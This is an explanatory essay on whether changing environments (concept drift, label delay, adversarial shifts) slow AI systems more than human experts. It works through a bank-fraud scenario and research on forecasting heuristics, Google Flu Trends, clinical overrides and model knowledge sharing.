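# Whether a Changing Environment Slows AI More Than It Slows Human Experts

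## How experience goes stale, for people and for AI systems

An environment is nonstationary when its regularities change over time, so that past data describe it less and less well. Fraud, financial markets, online speech and world politics are all nonstationary. A fraud analyst with ten years in the job and a fraud model trained on ten years of payments both depend on the next payment resembling the old ones, and both get worse when it doesn't. People disagree about which gets worse by more. If change hurts software more, human experts should keep their advantage longest in the fields that change fastest, but if software recovers faster, experts should lose their advantage first in those fields.

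*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) restates probability theory's strict definition of a stationary process. The joint probabilities of any set of observations must stay the same when the whole set is shifted in time by any amount.

Any process that breaks this condition is nonstationary. Nearly every job breaks it somewhere, so an expert learns very little from the label alone.

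### A scam, week by week

Suppose a bank uses a fraud model to score every payment and holds those with high scores. An analyst decides which held payments to release and also checks a sample of the payments that weren't held. From years of cases, both the model and the analyst have learned that a payment from the customer's usual phone at a usual hour is almost always fine. In week 1, a gang starts phoning customers, posing as the bank, and persuades them to move their savings to a "safe account". The customers make the payments themselves, from their usual phones at usual hours, so the model gives these payments low scores. When one turns up in the analyst's sample, the analyst passes it too.

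This is concept drift, a change in what a given observation implies. If $X$ is everything the bank can see about a payment and $Y$ is whether it is fraud, the distribution of $X$ has hardly changed, but $P(Y \mid X)$, the chance of fraud given what the bank sees, has gone up for one familiar-looking type of payment.

Suppose that in the same week the bank signs up several thousand students, who pay late at night from new phones. Night payments multiply, so $P(X)$ changes, but each kind of night payment is as likely to be fraud as before, so $P(Y \mid X)$ does not. This is called covariate shift, and *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (Lee, Frenk and colleagues, 2025) uses the same notation. Old experience is still correct under covariate shift, but little of it covers the new cases. Under concept drift, some old experience is wrong, and more of that outdated experience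 makes judgments worse.

Terminology varies across the literature. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) defines concept drift as any change in the joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$. It calls the drift "real" when $P(Y \mid X)$ changes and "virtual" when only $P(X)$ does. The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) notes that some researchers call virtual drift "data drift", and others reserve "concept shift" for abrupt changes.

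### Waiting for the truth

In week 3 the first victims realise what has happened and complain. Once the bank confirms a complaint, the case has a label, meaning a confirmed outcome. The time between a decision and its label is the label delay. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives a delay of 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit, where the lender must wait for the loan to mature. Some labels never arrive. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) gives the examples of credit underwriting and medical screening, where outcomes are known only for accepted candidates. Similarly, a bank that blocks a payment often never learns whether it was fraudulent.

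Without labels, the bank could still use software that watches the inputs and raises an alarm when they start to look different. But such detectors rely on the assumption that inputs tend to change when their meaning does, and *Time to Retrain?* (2024) points out that they cannot find concept drift when the inputs stay the same. The safe-account scam is close to the worst case for these detectors, and for the analyst, who is looking at the same screen. The analyst can, however, get a label early by phoning the customer to ask, and a bank could automate that call.

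How stale experience becomes depends on how long the label delay is compared with how long the change takes. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) expresses this as a ratio, $\rho = \Delta / W$, where $\Delta$ is the label delay and $W$ is the time the drift takes. At $\rho = 0.25$, labels arrive while the pattern they describe is still around. At $\rho = 1$, incoming labels describe a mixture of old and new patterns. At $\rho = 2$, the old pattern is gone before its labels arrive. If the gang takes four weeks to move from one script to the next and labels take eight, every confirmed case of the old script arrives after the gang has dropped it. This is equally bad for a person and a model if both learn from outcomes.

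### Slow, sudden, recurring and hostile change

In week 4, an industry body issues a bulletin describing the scam. The bank then introduces a rule to hold any payment above £1,000 to an account the customer has never paid before. In week 5, the gang asks its victims for £900 at a time.

Here the opponent makes the change in response to the bank's defence. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks in network traffic, argues that a defence which waits to measure drift before reacting always lags behind an adversary who chooses when the change happens. Recovery can also undo itself, because adapting the defence can prompt the opponent to change again, whereas adapting to the weather does not change the weather.

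Other changes aren't deliberate, and the main thing to know about them is their speed. A sudden change replaces the old pattern all at once. Slow change can be a mixture, in which new cases appear among the old ones and make up a growing share, or a series of small steps. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) defines the step-by-step kind as change in which every step takes the environment further from the old pattern and nearer to the new one, and gives the drift of card-fraud patterns over time as an example. Slow change does less damage per day but is harder to spot. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) observes that in the early days of a mixture, the few new cases are easy to confuse with random noise. Three odd complaints in a month could be a new scam or a coincidence, and a learner that reacts to every such cluster will often be reacting to noise.

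A regime change is an abrupt and lasting change in the rules that generate outcomes. For example, a law might require banks to refund scam victims from week 9. Customers would then report losses they used to keep quiet about, and a few would report losses they never had. The term is most common in finance. *Regime Changes and Financial Markets* (Ang and Timmermann, 2012) describes markets that switch behaviour abruptly and then stay in the new pattern for several periods. The switches it discusses often coincide with changes in regulation or policy.

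Some changes recur, like holiday spending or a gift-card scam that returns each December. Old experience then becomes useful again, provided the learner recognises what has returned. *Data Reuse in Non-Stationary Learning* (Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi, 2026) studies a learner tracking a hidden value that jumps around within a small set. Reusing data from earlier visits to the same value makes the estimates steadier. But each jump takes time to detect, and the learner attributes observations from that interval to the wrong value. These errors accumulate with reuse, so the learner does best with an intermediate amount of it. A veteran analyst who says "I've seen this one before" is also reusing old experience, and may be misled by past cases matched to the wrong pattern.

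### How each side can update

The analyst can learn from personal experience, by handling cases and seeing their outcomes, or from instruction, such as the week 4 bulletin or a word from a colleague. The bank can also change the rules, which alters what the analyst does even if the analyst has understood nothing, or hire someone who already knows the new scam. Most of these routes depend on the organisation's training, approvals and turnover, so how quickly one clever analyst learns is a poor guide to how quickly the bank adapts.

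An AI system can be updated in three ways. Retraining changes the model's internal parameters by training it on newer data. Fresh context, which applies to language models, means giving the model current information at the moment of use, which it can act on without any change to its parameters. The bank can also put hand-written rules in front of a model, as it did with the £1,000 limit.

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compares retraining a model with putting its past experience in context. Context needs no training and is ready for the next task, but space is limited, so only some experiences fit. Changes to the parameters last, but they take more compute, and an update that helps with one task can hurt another. On 109 tasks, mostly in software and data work, a small language model succeeded 28.8% of the time with no memory of earlier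 tasks. Its success rate rose to 49.4% with its own earlier attempts in context, and to 51.6% when parameter updates by reinforcement learning were added. But with earlier attempts in context, the model often skipped inspecting and checking the current task, which matters a good deal when the environment changes. The reinforcement learning partly restored those habits.

The context can hold written lessons instead of raw history. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, gave a model with fixed parameters a store of short lessons drawn from its past conversations on a simulated banking help desk. Telling the system only whether it was right or wrong after each conversation raised the success rate to 1.6 times the baseline. Supplying the correct solution after each failure raised it to 2.6 times. Once a lesson is in the store, every connected agent can read it, whereas human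 analysts can't read each other's memories. The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, and the verdicts in their benchmark were always correct and arrived at the end of each conversation, whereas a fraud desk might wait months for one. The environment also stayed the same in both of these experiments, so they measure how fast a system learns a fixed environment, which is related to how fast it recovers after a change but isn't the same thing.

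People and AI systems have similar ways of catching up with change. Retraining a model is like a person learning from experience, since both usually have to wait for labels. Giving a model fresh context is like instructing a person, since both methods need somebody who already knows what has changed and can then work the same morning. A written rule applies to both the analyst and the model. So comparing an analyst who has read the bulletin with a model waiting for its next retraining largely compares being told about a change with waiting to learn it from labels.

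Some updates concern the organization itself rather than the outside world. *FraudFox* (2026), a design for a fraud-detection system, treats adapting to fraudsters and adapting to changes in the company's own constraints as separate problems. If a bank decides it can afford fewer investigations, the right decision on a payment may change even though the fraudsters have done nothing new.

### Loss and recovery

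Two quantities describe how a learner takes a change. One is the loss of accuracy just after it. The other is the recovery time, from the change until performance is back at its earlier level. Haug et al. (2022), in *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams*, give formulas for both. Let the change come at time $t_d$, and let $\bar L_{\text{before}}$ and $\bar L_{\text{after}}$ be the average error over equally long windows on either side of it. Then

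$$\text{loss} = \bar L_{\text{after}} - \bar L_{\text{before}}, \qquad \text{recovery time} = t_{\text{res}} - t_d,$$

where $t_{\text{res}}$ is the first time after the change at which the error is no higher than $\bar L_{\text{before}}$. The error at $t_{\text{res}}$ should itself be an average over a batch of cases. Otherwise one lucky guess stops the clock.

Psychologists measure people in much the same way. In *The importance of change communication and state motivation when adapting to changes*, Stasielowicz (2024) had 300 people rate the potential of stocks from 0 to 30, using a credit rating and a profit figure, with feedback after every answer. Profit counted for more until halfway through, when the weights switched and the credit rating counted for more. The average error had fallen to 1.73 points before the switch. It rose to 3.13 in the next block of 16 ratings, then fell to 2.33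 and 2.17 in the following two blocks, so it was still above its earlier level after 48 ratings.

Some participants got a hint at the start that the weights might change and another, right after the switch, that they had changed. Stasielowicz estimates that error jumped by 1.56 points without hints, and that the two hints together cut this jump by 0.50 points. The early hint alone had no clear effect. Neither the early hint alone nor the two together noticeably changed how fast people relearned afterwards. Because the hints affected the jump in error but not noticeably the speed of relearning, there is good reason to report the two separately.

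Both measures can mislead. Defining recovery as a return to the earlier level favors a learner whose earlier level was poor, and that level may be out of reach for anyone if the new environment is harder. *Employing chunk size adaptation to overcome concept drift* (2021) describes a remedy from Shaker and Hüllermeier, which counts recovery as complete when performance passes 95% of what the learner achieves on data containing only the new pattern.

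Accuracy can also change without any learning or forgetting. Suppose a model catches 80% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of honest payments. If 100 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent, about 7% of its flags are correct. If 500 are fraudulent, about 29% are correct, even though the model hasn't changed. Prati and de Faria therefore monitor the share of frauds caught and the share of honest payments let through, since neither depends on how common fraud is.

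### Two questions that people run together

People arguing about whether change slows AI more than it slows humans often cite evidence only on whether it slows AI at all.

Lee and colleagues trained models to predict whether students would answer exercises correctly, then tested them on data from later school years, up to four years on. Every model got worse. The most stable, an older statistical model with about 2,000 adjustable parameters, lost about 0.03 on AUC, a score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The one with the most parameters, about 12 million, lost about 0.17. This is decent evidence that AI performs worse as its environment changes if nobody retrains it. The study did not test teachers, so we can't tell from it whether their sense of what students find hard would have become outdated more slowly.

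In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the outside world limits how fast AI can improve wherever mistakes are costly and simulation is hard. They contrast AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing itself for a few hours, with self-driving cars, which took over two decades of driving, collecting data and improving. They may well be right about the limit, but this broader argument is also compatible with people being slower than AI.

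Suppose the fraud desk waits eight weeks for labels, after which the model needs one more week to recover and the analyst needs four. The model then recovers in nine weeks and the analyst in twelve. With instant labels, they would have taken one week and four. Slow labels therefore make the model's recovery nine times as long and the analyst's only three times as long, but the model still recovers first. The claim that change "hits AI harder" is right if it refers to this relative slowdown, but an employer choosing between the two would care about total recovery time.

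In most banks, the model also depends on the analysts, because its labels come from their work investigating complaints and confirming fraud. If a bank lets its analysts go after week 12, its model may recover more slowly from the next scam.

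## The case that a changing world holds AI back

Some people expect change to hold AI back for two separate reasons. Psychologists who study rules of thumb argue that complex algorithms cope worse with change than human judgment does. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI has to learn from a world where feedback is slow and mistakes have serious consequences. These conditions would limit AI even if people were slower.

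### The stable-world principle

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer is the best-known defender of human judgment in this debate. In Behavioral Scientist's *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, he argues that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with large amounts of data, while human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty, whether data are plentiful or not. He calls this the stable-world principle. Chess, Go and face recognition are fairly stable, but policing, sport and business can change quickly.

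A mind with less data and less computing power may do better by using a simple rule. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) gives the example of a baseball outfielder catching a ball. The fielder could calculate the landing point from the wind and the ball's speed, angle and spin, but can also just watch the ball and adjust running speed to keep the angle of gaze constant. A gust of wind that makes the calculation wrong also changes the angle of gaze, and the fielder speeds up or slows down to correct it. The rule contains no data about earlier balls, so very little in it can go out of date.

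The statistical version of the argument uses bias and variance. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a new sample of cases from the same environment. The model's bias is the gap between its average prediction and the true average. Its variance is how much its predictions scatter from one sample to the next. For squared error,

$$\text{expected error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise},$$

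where noise is the part that nobody can predict. Extra parameters tend to lower the bias, because the model can fit more kinds of pattern, and to raise the variance, because it can also fit the accidents of its sample. A crude rule with no parameters has nothing to estimate and so can't overfit. It beats the bigger model whenever its extra bias costs less than the bigger model's variance.

Suppose the bank's fraud model has learned that payments made just after 2 a.m. to one online bank are suspicious. If it learned this from a dozen coincidences, that is overfitting, and more data would fix it. But if a gang really did work that way until the police caught it, the model learned a true pattern that is now useless. More data from the same years would only have confirmed that pattern.

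The formula above covers only the coincidences, because it assumes that new cases come from the same environment as the training sample. It is a good reason to distrust big models trained on little data, but it isn't an argument about change. Gigerenzer's argument about change also requires that models with many parameters hold more of the detail that goes out of date and are slow to lose it.

### Google Flu Trends and last week's number

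The main example is Google Flu Trends, a system that used people's searches to estimate what share of US doctor visits in the current week were for flu. Google's engineers chose 45 search variables out of 50 million queries and fitted them to data from 2003 to 2007. When they tested the model on 2007 and 2008, its estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The first swine flu cases came in March 2009 and the peak in October, and the model, which had learned to associate flu with winter, missed it. Google raised the number of variables to about 160, but the new version overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. After two more updates, Google shut the system down in 2015.

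Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, compared this record with a rule they call the recency heuristic. Gigerenzer was one of the team. If $o_t$ is the official figure for week $t$ and $p_t$ is the prediction for that week, the rule is

$$p_t = o_{t-1}.$$

The rule predicts that this week will be like last week. The CDC publishes each week's figure on the following Friday, so its prediction comes near the end of the week being predicted. The comparison covered every week with a Google prediction, from March 18, 2007 to August 9, 2015. The mean absolute error was 0.20 percentage points for the rule and 0.38 for Google Flu Trends. The rule was also closer in most weeks in each of the ten US surveillance regions.

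The CDC revises its figures, and these results use the final ones, which nobody had at the time. The researchers therefore reran the comparison with the initial reports, which are missing for some summer and early autumn weeks. The rule's error was then 0.27 and Google's was 0.42, a smaller but still large lead for the rule.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues give several reasons for Google's errors, and most of them concern change. The seasonal pattern broke in 2009. Media reports later prompted healthy people to search for flu out of curiosity, which is concept drift because the same search no longer implied the same chance of illness. The first two versions of the model also got progressively worse after their introduction. This is decent evidence that a large model can become outdated while a trivial rule stays accurate.

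It is much weaker evidence about people and AI, because no person made any of the predictions, and a computer can copy last week's number as easily as a doctor can. The researchers also tested a two-parameter linear regression on that number, refitted every week. It did about as well as the rule on the final figures and had a slightly lower mean error, 0.24, on the initial ones. So a small statistical model kept up when it was refitted weekly.

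Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, describe their rule as "psychological AI". They take the idea from the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who wanted to make computers smart by using insights into how people decide. On that reading, the flu result is advice about which algorithm to build.

The rule also had the advantage of using the correct figure from the week before, whereas Google's original model used only search data. The rule's label delay, to use the term from fraud detection, was about a week. A bank that waits months for its fraud labels can't use a rule like this because it doesn't yet know last week's fraud rate.

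### Simple or adaptable?

Castle (2021), in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, argues that Gigerenzer's team confused simplicity with adaptability. Suppose a quantity varies around an average with noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the average suddenly jumps by $d$. A forecaster has learned the old average perfectly but hasn't noticed the jump. From then on, the expected squared errors are

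$$\text{old average: } \sigma^2 + d^2, \qquad \text{last value: } 2\sigma^2 .$$

The last-value rule misses the jump once, and its forecasts are then centred on the new average. But each forecast copies last week's noise, which doubles the variance of its error. If $\sigma = 1$ and $d = 3$, the expected squared error after that first miss is 10 for the old average and 2 for the last value. Without a jump, the figures are 1 and 2.

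The old average is about as simple as a forecast can be, and it fails badly here. The flu study contains a similar case. Copying the same week of the previous year was just as simple as copying last week, but it had a mean absolute error of 0.73, almost twice Google's. The recency heuristic had the advantage that its one data point was always new.

Castle adds that complex models can be adaptable too, and that the winner of the M4 forecasting competition was highly complex. It combined a neural network with exponential smoothing, an older method that gives recent data more weight. Given this result, Gigerenzer goes too far, at least about forecasting in general, when he says in Fractal's *Human decision making in the time of growing automation* that there is "no evidence" that deep learning and complex models do better than simple rules under uncertainty.

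The recency heuristic also predicts too few cases when infections grow steadily. If infections double every week, it always predicts half the true number. In their reply, Katsikopoulos and colleagues tested a second rule, which assumes that last week's rise will repeat. After weeks with 100 and 200 cases, it predicts 300. If cases double to 400, that is still too low, but closer than the recency heuristic's prediction of 200. On the flu data, accounting for the trend improved the mean absolute error only slightly.

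Gigerenzer's team and Castle disagree about how far better statistics can help. Castle argues that a modeller can start with a huge number of candidate variables and avoid overfitting by keeping only those that pass a very strict significance test. Gigerenzer's team replies that Google cut 50 million candidates to 45 and still failed. Castle's proposal is slightly different from choosing the 45 best performers, but the team is right that no selection test on past data can rule out a future shock. Otherwise, the two sides are closer than they sound. Gigerenzer's team accepts that simple and complex models each do better in some situations, and calls for research to map them. It also welcomes a suggestion by Ben Taieb and Taylor, in *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting*, that machine-learning models trained across many datasets at once might beat simple rules even in unstable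 environments.

### Do experts think like the simple rule?

Gigerenzer's argument extends from the flu study to human experts only if experts use simple, adaptable rules when things change. Sometimes they do. Managers at an airline and a clothing company reported using the rule that a past customer will keep buying if the last purchase was within nine months. Katsikopoulos and colleagues describe a test in which this rule had an error rate of 23% at the airline and 17% at the clothing company, compared with 27% and 25% for a statistical model of customer behaviour. At an online CD retailer, the rule and the model had equal error rates. The managers had apparently learned something useful, though the comparison doesn't isolate periods in which customers changed their habits.

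But other evidence in the same paper suggests that human experts have the same problem as the complex algorithms, doing well in stable conditions and losing to simple rules in volatile ones. The paper cites William Sherden's review of economic forecasting, which found that economists beat simple rules at predicting very stable quantities, such as government spending, roughly tied with them on moderately stable ones, such as economic growth, and lost to them on highly volatile ones, such as interest rates.

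The biggest gap in the relative version of the argument seems to me to be the step from "simple rules handle change better than complex models" to "experts handle change better than AI". An expert with twenty years of detailed experience may have just as much to unlearn as a large model, and the flu data don't show whether experts drop old patterns quickly.

### Broken legs

People may also have an advantage in noticing facts that no one thought to put in the model. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in the 1950s. A formula predicts with 90% confidence that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then someone learns that the professor has just broken a leg. The formula has no variable for broken legs, because they are too rare to have appeared in its data, but any sensible person would drop its prediction.

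A change in the environment can create a "broken leg" case, in which a model lacks a fact that should override its prediction. In the safe-account scam, an analyst can discover that fact by phoning the customer and hearing that "the bank" asked for the transfer.

Meehl wasn't recommending that experts override formulas freely. His 1954 book reviewed about twenty studies comparing clinicians with statistical prediction, and the statistics did at least as well in nearly all of them. Experts mistake ordinary cases for broken-leg exceptions. Reversing a formula's yes-or-no prediction helps only when the prediction was wrong. Suppose a formula is right in 90 cases out of 100, and an analyst reverses ten predictions, three of which were wrong. The analyst fixes three cases and spoils seven, so accuracy falls to 86%.

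An analyst who reverses some of a formula's decisions improves accuracy only if more than half of the reversed decisions were wrong. If the formula is wrong 10% of the time, the analyst has to pick out cases that are more than five times as error-prone as average. If the environment changes and the formula becomes wrong 40% of the time, that threshold falls to 1.25 times. Change therefore makes human overrides much more likely to help, which is a good reason to keep experts involved. But the analyst has to know that the formula has deteriorated, and no one can tell while the labels are slow to arrive.

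The example also depends on who has the information. Meehl's formula had a fixed list of inputs, but a system that could read the professor's messages might learn about the broken leg before the professor's colleagues did.

### Reasoning from theories

Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, reject the view that AI will replace human decision making under uncertainty. They argue that AI predicts from past data, while people reason forward from theories about cause and effect. People can use a theory to choose an experiment, which then produces data that didn't exist before. Their main example is powered flight. Around 1900, the record of failed attempts gave little reason to expect success, but the Wright brothers had a causal theory of the problem and tested its parts.

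This may be the best argument for human experts in a changing environment, because a good theory could let them start adjusting before the change happens. In week 8, before the refund law takes effect, an analyst who thinks about incentives can already predict that refunds will bring more reports, including false ones. A model trained only on past payments has no cases with refunds, so it can't adjust until those cases arrive.

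The flight example doesn't establish that people can reliably use theories to adapt to change. The physics of flight didn't change in 1903, so the example shows discovery more than adaptation. It was also chosen in hindsight, as a success. Many inventors had theories of flight that contradicted the record, and most of those theories were wrong. We would have to count them too to know whether theories help people through change.

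*A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig*, an online reply, starts with the speed of AI progress. In a 2022 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. A year later, the estimate was 2047. The review also notes that early language models struggled to count to ten, while later ones pass the bar exam. This progress is a reason not to treat the limits of a 2024 model as permanent, but better exam results don't by themselves show that a system can foresee the effects of a new law.

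A more direct problem for Felin and Holweg's argument is that language models learn from text full of human theories. Economics textbooks, for example, explain that refunds encourage false claims. The contrast between theory and data is therefore much sharper for a fraud model that uses only payment data than for a system that can read the law and reason about it.

### Learning from a slow world

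Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, makes the case in absolute terms. In their self-driving example, the risk of serious mistakes slows learning. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for improving the software. But each round could be only somewhat larger than the last, because a car that drives badly on a public road can kill someone. Even for less dangerous tasks, such as booking travel or customer service, Narayanan and Kapoor think mistakes are serious enough to make learning on the job difficult.

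They add that much of what an organisation knows isn't written down. An AI system can't learn it by reading, so the cycle of trying, failing and improving may have to happen separately in each industry, or even each company. Privacy concerns and regulation can stop companies from pooling what they learn. And when AI has to go beyond existing human knowledge, it may need experiments on people or organisations, from drug trials to tests of economic policy. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that societies won't let such experiments multiply quickly, and they think societies shouldn't.

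The essay doesn't discuss environments whose patterns change after a system has been trained. The closest it comes is saying that developers of complex models find it hard to anticipate every condition in which a model will be used. Its example is the health-software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly predicting what doctors had already worked out. This design error would have made the tool fail even in a hospital where nothing changed.

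The essay also doesn't compare how fast AI and people learn from slow feedback. It predicts that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, but the reason it gives is that people are already near the limit of what anyone can predict. It also mentions that language models can learn from a few examples in context, though only for a limited set of tasks.

Still, the argument also applies to change. If a system needs a year of careful deployment to learn an environment that changes every six months, what it learns will always be out of date. Harmful errors and limits on experiments would slow people too, since a central banker can't run trial recessions either. Of the essay's reasons, tacit knowledge best supports the claim that people recover first, because an analyst who sits with colleagues hears about an odd new kind of complaint long before anyone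 enters it in the database used to train an AI system.

*Lab vs. Life*, a sympathetic review of the essay, describes how believers in faster progress might respond. Some skills, such as writing code, are easier to develop in a laboratory, and a system that became very good at them might gain general abilities that let it learn other skills from fewer rounds of feedback, even if each round were still slow. The review treats this as an open question.

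In the essay's own historical example, human institutions adapted slowly. Electric motors took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to produce clear productivity gains, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings, their production lines and the way they hired and trained people. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be gradual even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly, because many of the limits lie outside the AI system.

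In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think how quickly people and organisations change will limit its effects more than its capabilities will. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced.

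Their medical example is a drug that AI helps to discover quickly but that still needs years of clinical trials, which they think reform might speed up. Approval processes can also delay recovery after a change. If a bank takes six months to approve a new fraud model, recovery takes at least six months, even if retraining takes an afternoon. That delay puts AI at a disadvantage only if the bank approves new instructions for its analysts faster than it approves new models.

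## The case that a changing world favours AI

The opposing argument compares AI with the experts it might replace. Its four steps come from different people, most of whom were arguing about something else.

### Experts go stale too

Human experience also loses value when the environment changes, so a change that hurts an AI system's performance also lowers the human performance it has to match. The blog Performative Bafflement comes closest to making this argument in a scathing review of Gigerenzer's 2022 book *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World*. Gigerenzer lists hiring, bail decisions and cancer treatment among the tasks that lack good theory, reliable data or a stable world, and he concludes that AI's power there is often a mirage. The reviewer replies that "unaided humans are going to do MUCH WORSE".

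This is the right comparison, but the review contains few measurements. The best one concerns driving. Gigerenzer predicted that no car would ever drive itself everywhere, and that cities would instead redesign their roads to be predictable enough for algorithms. The reviewer answers that Waymo's driverless cars have 85% fewer injury-causing crashes per mile than human drivers. That is good evidence that AI can cope with surprises, at least in the places where Waymo chooses to operate. But surprises such as a swerving cyclist happen even in a fairly stable environment, so the crash figure is weaker evidence that AI can cope with a changing one.

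In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton applies the same standard to discrimination. He thinks the aim should be AI that is much less biased than "the systems they replace", even if it isn't free of bias. Applied to change, the standard looks like this. Let $a$ and $h$ be the accuracy of the AI and the human expert before a change, and let $\Delta a$ and $\Delta h$ be what each loses. The AI is still ahead afterwards if

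$$\Delta a < \Delta h + (a - h).$$

Suppose a model catches 80% of frauds and the analysts catch 75%. If a new scam lowers the analysts' rate by 20 points, the model's rate can fall by almost 25 and still be higher. If the scam lowers the analysts' rate by only 2 points, the model's can fall by almost 7. Performative Bafflement argues that people are worse than AI at uncertain tasks, which is a claim about the gap between them, $a - h$. Neither the reviewer nor Hinton defends the further inference that experts also lose a lot when the world changes, which would make their loss, $\Delta h$, large. That inference needs evidence about how experts adjust.

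### One lesson, many copies

Hinton's better-known argument is that AI systems can share knowledge in a way people can't. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* quotes him from a 2023 conference: "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it." By contrast, teaching another person quantum mechanics is long and painful.

Hinton describes the mechanism in an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. Many copies of a model run on different computers and process different data. Each copy works out how its weights, the strengths of its internal connections, should change to absorb what it has seen. The copies then exchange these changes and all adopt the average. If $w$ is the shared set of weights, $n$ the number of copies and $\Delta w_i$ the change proposed by copy $i$, then

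$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta w_i .$$

With a trillion connections, the copies exchange on the order of a trillion bits.

Pooling experience could matter a great deal when a new pattern is rare. Suppose one payment in 10,000 belongs to a new scam and each analyst checks 100 payments a day. A single analyst sees the scam about once every 100 days. A thousand analysts see ten cases a day between them, but after a week hardly any of them has seen more than one, and those who have seen one may dismiss it as an oddity. A thousand copies of a model checking payments at the same rate also see ten cases a day, and they can learn from all of those cases together.

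The formula also shows that Hinton's slogan is too strong. If only one copy in a thousand has encountered the scam, the average contains a thousandth of that copy's change, which may be too little to alter any decision. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggests ways around simple averaging in *What fully automated firms will look like*. He imagines a company run entirely by AI, in which a central model sends out specialised copies of itself and reabsorbs what they learn through written summaries, shared internal representations or direct edits to its weights. Human firms can't do this because "biological brains don't allow information to be copy-pasted", so they spend years teaching each new employee.

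Patel describes future systems that can do almost anything a person can, and is only "25% sure" that the essay is roughly right about how firms using them will work. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem have already tested a simpler version, a shared store of written lessons, on a simulated help desk.

Neither Hinton nor Patel argues specifically that copying helps AI recover from change. Quantum mechanics is hard to teach, but it doesn't go out of date while the student is learning it. That fast sharing leads to fast recovery is an inference, though a fairly safe one when the copies have something correct to share. Pooling shortens the wait for enough cases, but it doesn't reduce label delay, because a thousand copies wait just as long as one for the first victim to complain.

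### Reading the new rule

A language model can act on a new rule as soon as someone puts the rule in its context. In *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023), OpenAI claimed that such models "can instantly adapt to policy updates", while some human moderators take longer to digest them. OpenAI sells these models, but it acknowledged in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still beat a model that reasons directly from a written policy.

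Moderation is a favourable case for AI because the company that writes the rule also decides which answers are correct. The new rule is the change, and the model can read it on the day it takes effect. A fraud bulletin, by contrast, describes a change that somebody else made earlier. In the safe-account scam, the bulletin arrives in week 4, so a model that needs it is three weeks late, as is the analyst.

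A language model might still gain time by reading more than an analyst can. It could read every complaint and every warning from other banks on the night they arrive. This applies OpenAI's argument about rules to reports about the world, which OpenAI itself doesn't do. Unlike a company's own policy, which is correct by definition, such reports can be wrong or planted.

### Faster opponents

The security researcher Bruce Schneier has warned for years that AI will speed up attacks on human institutions. In *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity* (2021), he uses "hacking" broadly, to include finding loopholes in tax codes and financial rules. He writes that society's defences against such hacks "were developed when hackers were humans, and reflect human speed, scale, and scope". A tax authority that closes one loophole every few years can't deal with dozens at once.

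This suggests that when opponents speed up, the slowest defender falls behind first. In the earlier example, labels arrive after eight weeks, the model recovers from a new scam in nine weeks, and the analyst recovers in twelve. The table shows how long each stays fully recovered before the gang changes its script again.

| The gang changes its script every | Model fully recovered for | Analyst fully recovered for |
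|---|---|---|
| 26 weeks | 17 weeks | 14 weeks |
| 10 weeks | 1 week | never |
| 8 weeks | never | never |

When opponents change every 10 weeks instead of every 26, both the model and the analyst do worse, but only the analyst fails to catch up before the next change. At 8 weeks the model no longer fully recovers either, though it may still do better than the analyst while both are behind. Faster change therefore favours the faster learner only up to a limit, and that limit is lower when labels arrive slowly.

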